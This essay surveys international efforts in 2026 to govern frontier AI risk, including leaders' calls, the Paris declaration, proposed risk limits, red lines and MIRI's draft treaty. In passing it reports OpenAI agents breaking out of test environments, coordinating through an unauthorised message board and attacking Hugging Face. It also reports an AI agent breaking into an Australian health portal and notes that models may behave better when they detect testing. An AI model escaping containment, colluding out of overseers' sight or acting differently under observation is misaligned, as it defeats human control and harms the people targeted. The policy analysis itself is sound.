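Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, apparently counting one per name. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or Finland was counted twice. The call remains open to other leaders.

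The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. About 6% of the world's people live in them, or 9% if von der Leyen's signature covers the whole European Union. No country in Latin America or South Asia was on the launch list.

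The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. That week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

### Two promises from Seoul

Governments had discussed thresholds before. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work together to identify thresholds for severe risk and prepare proposals for the following summit. The United States, then under President Biden, was among them. China attended but did not sign.

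The companies partly kept the commitments they made in Seoul. About a dozen had published safety frameworks by March 2025, but each chose its own thresholds, and several made their rules depend on what rivals did. The thresholds were mostly based on dangerous capabilities rather than probabilities of harm. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which were voluntary and which no outside body was responsible for enforcing.

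The governments' promise produced less. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security, so its refusal did not come from a wish for fewer rules.

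### A panel and a dialogue for every country

Most of the world was not involved in the Seoul promises. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven, all of them developed, took part in all (cited in UN DESA, *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies to include the countries that had been left out. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all 193 member states a place to discuss it, with sessions in 2026 and 2027.

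Neither body can make rules. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* describes the resolution that created them as non-binding, and the resolution excludes military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. A government such as Malawi's can now get a scientific account of the danger from a source other than a developer, and can state its view to the countries that host the developers, but it can't make those countries respond.

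### The General Assembly week

Aguirre reports that on 21 September, the day of the leaders' call, the scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel had examined July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

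In his last address to the assembled leaders as Secretary-General on Tuesday, António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, which would allow development to continue but doesn't specify how fast. President Trump, speaking the same day, said "There is no global government" (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026) and rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In the whole debate, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

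On Wednesday the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject belonged there because AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

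Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what one scientist and three executives asked for when they addressed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. If governments enforced this, it would be stricter than anything in the leaders' call, because developers would have to show that a system was safe before building it. Xinhua doesn't report who would judge the evidence.

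Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced such weapons in a 1972 treaty, so they would give up little by agreeing to the ban. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, a way for states to verify one another's commitments, and notification of incidents that affect global security.

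Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, was the most wary of concentrated power. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted open-source AI to be used more. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. In Xinhua's account, none of the four speakers suggested a maximum level of risk.

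#### American refusal and Chinese support

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the same body that his government totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The later wording is slightly milder because it leaves room for talks.

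China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, but it stayed off the leaders' list. It may prefer an institution it designs itself, or it may not want foreign evaluators examining Chinese models. Supporting global governance in principle also requires little of China as long as the United States blocks it.

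The two governments can still deal with each other directly. In mid-September the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation had reported "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a deal benefits everyone if it stops an escaped model from being mistaken for an attack, but a deal between two governments normally gives no rights to anyone else. After another break-in like the one at its health data portal, Australia would still depend on one of the two governments choosing to warn it.

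### The Paris declaration of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on a declaration that companies could also sign. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three groups of commitments.

The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories will also share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

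Several of these promises are weaker than they appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will shut down only operations "within their control", which excludes a model whose weights are public or one that has copied itself onto other people's machines. Developers must follow only the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main authority is the US government, which did not sign the call.

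For people abroad, the most useful passage may be one about liability. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty. A law could do both by making developers pay without proof of fault, but it could also provide certainty by capping what they owe.

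#### Nine states and nine companies

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. By 10 November the Dutch page had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but listed only nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, was missing. The Dutch version also cites an urgent need for results in "verification", a word that the Canadian version lacks in that passage.

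According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), neither Google nor Meta signed, and the lists include no Chinese developer. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions without signing. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits.

#### Whether it binds anyone

The Paris declaration does not look like a treaty, since it has no provisions for ratification, entry into force or disputes. Companies signed it alongside governments, which is possible for a political statement but not for an ordinary treaty. Three days later, Britain and Norway signed a separate statement on AI cooperation. Unlike the Paris declaration, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explicitly states that it creates no legal rights or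 obligations.

A lawyer might therefore argue that the governments bound themselves by a public promise, as France did in 1974 when it promised to end atmospheric tests. But a promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" is less definite, so it would be much harder to show that a government had broken it. The clearest promise in the declaration, to install shutdown mechanisms, comes from companies, which nobody can sue in that court.

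### Reasons for signing and for staying out

Before the call was published, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, as quoted in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He is right that governments tolerate from AI companies what they would not tolerate from arms manufacturers. But Norway could not shut down an American company of either kind, which is presumably why he was telephoning other leaders.

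The September signatories say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and that leading scientists and executives warn that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage it. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The Paris signatories add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. These reasons for working together would apply even to a country that thought the present level of risk acceptable.

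The Trump administration objects first on grounds of sovereignty. Kratsios has said that a good future with AI depends on the independence of nations rather than bureaucratic management. But an AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's website also intrudes on that government's independence. Australia's prime minister, Albanese, signed the call and two days later told reporters about such a break-in.

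A related objection is that an international institution would be less accountable to voters. Americans can vote out a president who regulates AI badly, but they can't vote out the institution's staff. This is a serious problem if the institution can order companies to stop, and much less of one if it only tests models and convenes meetings. American regulation raises the same problem abroad, since people in Malawi can't vote out the American president.

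The administration called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and fear of losing to China makes it reluctant to accept any restraint. That fear is reasonable if only American companies would obey the rules. It is a weaker argument against rules that China also accepted and that each side could check. The leaders' call proposes verification to allow such checks. But reliably detecting a secret training run may not be possible, and a government that doubts it is has a good reason to hold back.

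At the February 2025 summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that safety regulation could entrench incumbents. When a huge company asks for such regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Outside testing that costs $10 million would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Governments can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Hugging Face signed the Paris declaration, which is some evidence against Vance's worry, though the declaration also defends the benefits of open-weight models, on which both companies depend.

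### A request to be consulted

The two documents are closer to a request for consent than to consent itself. Nobody asked the 22 leaders to approve a level of risk, so they neither accepted nor refused one. The signatories of at least one of the texts now come from 24 countries with about 9% of the world's people, or 12% if the whole European Union is counted. A worldwide version of the EU's voting rule would require 107 states. The leaders signed without a popular vote, and some, such as those of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, lead governments that voters did not choose.

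The September signatories are in effect asking for consultation, which might come late because a model already exists by the time it crosses a capability threshold. If an institution learned of dangerous capabilities as slowly as the public learned of the Australian break-in, it would convene states to discuss a model that its developer had already released and perhaps replaced.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, thinks governments should stop asking and use the powers they have. He wants every country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of development, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Losing customers throughout the European Union, Canada and Australia would hurt OpenAI, whereas a ban in Iceland alone would not. Access to their combined market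 is the signatories' best source of influence, but using it would mean giving up the models or risking American retaliation. The European Union has also recently been postponing AI rules rather than adding them.

Burnham's planned G20 agreement would at least bring the missing governments into the negotiations. The United States, China and India are all members, and the African Union, which also has a seat, would represent Malawi. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there as easily as in the Security Council.

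## Proposals for an agreed limit on frontier AI risk

The declarations that governments signed in 2026 set no maximum risk. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners have proposed setting a maximum probability of catastrophe, listing things that AI must never do or be able to do, or banning the most advanced AI until it is safe. Any of these limits would need someone to judge whether developers have complied, and a way to deal with countries that cheat or refuse to join.

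### A maximum probability

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, bases his limit on the risk people accept from nuclear power. He argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction of only one in 100 million to one in a billion. He said in testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* that the human race would find something close to one in 100 million a year reasonable.

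By his own comparison, the limit should arguably be much lower. UN agencies estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Extinction would kill two million times as many, so a limit lowered in proportion would be one in 20 trillion.

But the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. A one-in-100-million chance of killing eight billion people means 80 expected deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today and thinks frontier AI will save more than 80 lives a year should accept a higher risk than Russell does. His figure makes more sense for someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, or who thinks people may refuse a risk even if they would gain from it on average. He presents the figure as what humanity would accept, but no one has asked people around the world whether they would accept it.

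#### One in a million of what?

Governments that agreed on a numerical limit would still have to decide what it applied to. A limit of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths each time someone takes the maximum risk allowed. The table assumes that ten developers together release 50 frontier models a year and that the risks are independent.

| Limit on the chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Chance of extinction over 50 years |
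|---|---|---|
| One in a million per model | 400,000 | 1 in 400 |
| One in a million per developer per year | 80,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One in a million per year worldwide | 8,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One in 100 million per year worldwide | 80 | 1 in 2 million |

A limit per model lets a company take more total risk by releasing more models. A worldwide limit avoids this, but someone has to divide the permitted risk among developers, and governments have never agreed on how to divide the global carbon budget.

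Dividing the world's permitted risk among countries by population would give real power to countries without AI developers. Malawi would own about 0.27% of it. An American company would have to buy shares from countries like Malawi before it could release a model, and those countries could refuse to sell. However, such a market would need a reliable measure of each model's risk, which does not exist.

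#### Why nobody can show that a model complies

A standard statistical rule holds that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing in this way that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in 100 million would take 300 million years of frontier AI without a catastrophe. A laboratory can run millions of tests in a day, but each shows only what a model does in one artificial situation, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

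Engineers estimate small risks for a reactor by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. These estimates can still be wrong. A 1975 American study put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 a year for each reactor, but the worldwide record of power reactors is closer to one in 4,000. AI models have no parts with known failure rates, and an essay in the online magazine Persuasion quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside them.

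The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That is about right if a 10% risk is spread over 20 years, which gives 0.5% a year, or 500,000 times his limit. But the experts' figures are guesses, and guessing can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

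A very small estimate is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose an assessor puts a model's risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the assessment is seriously flawed and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, 100 times Russell's limit. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb relied on a flawed assessment of this kind.

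#### Who has to prove it

Russell replies that developers are responsible for proving that their systems are safe. He testified that nothing the chief executives say gives any reason to believe that the risk is close to an acceptable level. Drug companies and aircraft makers have to show that their products are safe before selling them, even when the tests are hard.

Who bears the burden of proof matters far more than whether the limit is one in a million or one in a billion, because nobody today could prove either compliance or a breach. Requiring developers to prove compliance would in effect ban new frontier models until the science improved, while requiring objectors to prove a breach would leave every developer unrestrained.

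Developers could also treat an agreed limit as permission to impose any risk below it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and kept testing below that limit for years. Similarly, a developer whose consultants estimated a risk of one in two million could say that governments had approved it. British safety law partly solves this problem by requiring employers to keep reducing a risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI treaty could include the same duty.

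*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) offers a way to act on a risk limit without measuring the risk exactly. Developers that used more than a set amount of training computation would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Because the auditors' judgement would replace the calculation, a country's power would depend on whether it had an institute in the network and whether its experts had a real part in the decision. Most countries have no such institute. The host government would also have to enforce any pause, and it could refuse if it wanted its company to beat competitors.

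### Red lines

A red line is an AI behaviour, capability or use that states or developers agree must never occur or be permitted. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Russell, met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
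- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call left the choice of red lines to governments. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments have made no such agreement. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, researchers in Beijing, argue that clear red lines are crucial for preventing existential risk and that the rules should constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems.

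#### How a capability stands in for a probability

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that some group tries to make a pandemic weapon, and that the group's chance of success is 1% without AI and 5% with a capable, poorly guarded model. The model raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, so it adds 10% × 4%, or 0.4 percentage points, to the yearly risk of a pandemic. A red line that keeps such models off the market removes those 0.4 points, and adopting it doesn't require agreement on the exact figures.

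Regulators can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, which is much easier than estimating how many people want to start a pandemic. But someone still has to guess at the probabilities when choosing where to set the red line. If an attempt were a hundred times less likely than in this example, the same line would prevent very little harm and might keep a useful biology tool from researchers. Red lines also don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

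A limit can forbid either an ability or an action. A rule against models that can copy themselves takes effect before any harm, but it also covers models that would never do it. The rule is easier to apply fairly if it covers only models that have copied themselves, but by then a copy may be running on someone else's computer. The Beijing scientists used both kinds of limit.

The attacks on the Australian health portal and on Hugging Face in 2026 came close to the proposed limit on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, depending on what counts as a serious loss. No government had adopted the limit, so it did not require any response.

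#### Recursive self-improvement

In September 2026, civil-society groups including AI Safety Connect, which brings together diplomats and AI safety researchers, issued a statement on limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The fear is that each generation would arrive faster than the last, until people could no longer follow or control the process. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board that month, shares this fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it.

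A limit on recursive self-improvement is hard to define because developers have already crossed the simplest version of it. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems, meaning that AI was speeding up AI development. A workable limit therefore has to specify how large a role AI may play. Governments could forbid AI from choosing research directions without human approval, or require a halt if progress became twice as fast as people could achieve alone. The first rule would be meaningless if people approved everything the AI suggested. The second would require an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which even the company may not know.

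Only the developer can see most of the evidence that it has crossed the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) proposes that large developers send the US government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research and how well people oversee it. They would have to report any important change within four business days. This would greatly improve what American officials know, but other governments would learn that a developer had crossed the limit only if the US government told them.

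#### After a crossing

The US government has shown that it can take an AI model offline worldwide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that a government order took two of America's most capable models offline everywhere for 18 days in June. No country without a leading developer could have done this, and foreign customers had no say in it.

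Red lines do give such countries more influence over which dangers to rule out, since they could help draw the lines in a body where each state has one vote. These countries would have little power afterwards unless the agreement let them start an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the convention's executive council can stop it. No member has ever used this right, partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

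An agreed limit would be hardest to enforce if a company's model exceeded it and the host state did nothing. Other countries could refuse to buy from the company, as they can now, and the limit would make it easier for them to act together. They would only have to agree that the model had exceeded the limit, rather than that it was dangerous.

### A ban with conditions for ending it

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The statement would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. By September 2026, lawmakers in the United States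 and Britain had introduced bills for such a ban (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and it doesn't require a numerical limit on risk. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed. The UN's scientific panel could, but AI companies employ many of the people who know most about frontier models, and a consensus would look questionable if it either excluded them or depended on them.

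"Public buy-in" is just as open to interpretation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. If most Americans came to support superintelligence, that would presumably meet the condition if it refers to the American public, but not if it refers to the whole world's. The worldwide reading would give people in Malawi a say in whether the most dangerous AI goes ahead, which they don't have now. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) suggests hearing from them through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the developers and national governments.

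The statement is too short to deal with defection, and a ban in one country would not protect its people from superintelligence built in another.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted the kind of treaty such a ban would need. It did so because, according to its *Summary* (2026), the most likely outcome is catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text. It argues that governments don't have to share MIRI's pessimism to support the agreement, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

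#### Limits on training

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in arithmetical operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training for an older model | Banned |

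Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They deliberately set the limit on training computation low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, and a technical body could permit larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

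If the true risk of such models were small, this would be much stricter than a limit on probability. Its advantage is that inspectors can count operations.

#### Finding the chips

Outsiders can see few traces of a training run, so the draft has inspectors monitor the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place them in declared sites. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings, and could rerun some of the declared work to check whether it matched the declaration. Members would also report planned transfers of chips 14 days in advance.

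New chips are the easiest part to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for printing their finest patterns. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

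The permitted 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of computation. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only 12 days, so a determined government could probably break the rule without getting caught. It would gain little from one run of that size. The same site would need 16 years to match the largest runs of 2025, which used about 500 times as much computation. The draft can't guarantee full compliance, but it would make a secret frontier project very difficult, at least with the methods of 2025.

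#### When methods improve

Better methods weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 243 times as many at the start. To hold abilities steady, governments would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

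The draft would ban research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways of training outside monitored sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors would interview researchers, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside some high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

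The proposed halt would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and its terms are already somewhat out of date. The 2025 proposal said that existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. A halt that let people keep using today's models would also have to stop those models from doing banned research, which means checking what they are asked to do. The proposal warned that such controls would be more invasive and that delay would make them necessary.

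#### Two governments on the council

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. An emergency change to the limits would last 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could send a representative to the division that defines restricted research, and the council could invite them to its discussions or later admit them as members. Until it was admitted, a country such as Malawi would have no vote on whether to raise the limit on training.

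Scher and colleagues argue that the small council could act quickly and reflects who actually builds frontier AI. They compare it to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that follows the nuclear model more closely, with a separate agreement to stop the spread of advanced chips.

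If the United States and China negotiated a limit on everyone's behalf, they would still accept too much risk. Together they have about 21% of the world's people. If they counted only their own citizens' losses and took 80% of the gains, they would tolerate almost four times the globally optimal level of risk. That is lower than the ten times tolerated by the single country in the earlier example, but the other 79% of humanity would have no way to object. Governments could reduce this danger by letting the two powers tighten the limits quickly but requiring a large majority of all members of the agreement to relax them.

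#### Joining, refusing and leaving

The agreement depends on both the United States and China joining, since their inspectors must approve every monitored training run. The proposal estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would need a couple of years if only the two countries paused. Because the political will for a full agreement probably doesn't exist yet, the proposal suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages.

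Members would normally not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. Members could still buy and run chips under supervision, which is the main reason for a country such as Japan to join. Malawi has almost no chips to lose, but it might join to keep its access to AI services, because the proposal suggests that members could also cut off outsiders' remote access.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. According to the proposal, chips in a few known places are easier to disable, which suggests that sabotage or force is among those means. Threatening a small country would be less risky, but neither power could safely attack the other's data centres. The council could make withdrawal less dangerous by limiting chip production,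 so that a member that left would have fewer chips for a sudden race.

Nuclear history gives limited reassurance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after joining. That is a fairly good record for bombs, but Scher and colleagues think one failure would be too many for superintelligence. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, find history more encouraging, since governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü used to head the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites, so he knows that rival states sometimes accept inspections.

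### Restraint without trust

The United States and China could agree on a limit without first trusting each other. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), by the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, argues that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. The model limits the process of development and deployment, so nobody would have to calculate a probability of extinction to tell whether a company was complying.

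Some illustrative numbers show when restraint is rational. Suppose each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of one is 1% if both hold back, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. Each country gains 4 if both hold back and 5 if both race, while a country that races alone gains 10 and leaves the other with nothing. After subtracting its expected loss, a country is left with:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
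|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | −8 |
| It races | 2 | −5 |

Each country does best if both hold back, but it should race unless it is more than 75% sure that its rival will hold back. Verification could provide that much confidence even if inspectors missed some violations.

The result changes if both governments think the danger is half as large. Racing is then worth 6 instead of 3.5 against a rival that holds back, and 0 instead of −4 against one that races. Each government would race whatever the other did, and would break an agreement whenever it expected to go unpunished. To keep such a government in compliance, an agreement would need both better inspection and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

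Shared warning signs could help because they can change what two rival governments believe at the same time. The governments could agree in advance to stop large training runs for a month while experts investigate certain events, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. If each government detected the event with its own instruments and concluded that the danger was twice what it had thought, pausing would become the better choice as long as the other also paused. Each could check this by monitoring the other's data centres, so neither would have to rely on the other's promises.

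Experiments give this idea some support. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play games in which they could avoid a shared disaster by paying enough into a common pool. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact amount needed, but groups that knew only a range almost always failed. AI resembles the second case, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. An agreed warning sign gives governments a definite point at which to act, though the danger might begin earlier.

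A rule between two powers would still leave other countries out unless it gave them a role, such as hosting monitoring stations, reporting incidents and supplying some of the neutral experts. Australia could then trigger the one-month halt by reporting that an AI agent had broken into its health portal, whereas at present it can only complain.

People disagree about whether to wait for a warning before acting. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Chatham House may be right about the politics, but a crisis large enough to persuade the US and China could also be irreversible. Governments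 could act on a smaller incident if they agreed beforehand on which warning signs call for action. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such an incident, and the US and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents within about three months of it.
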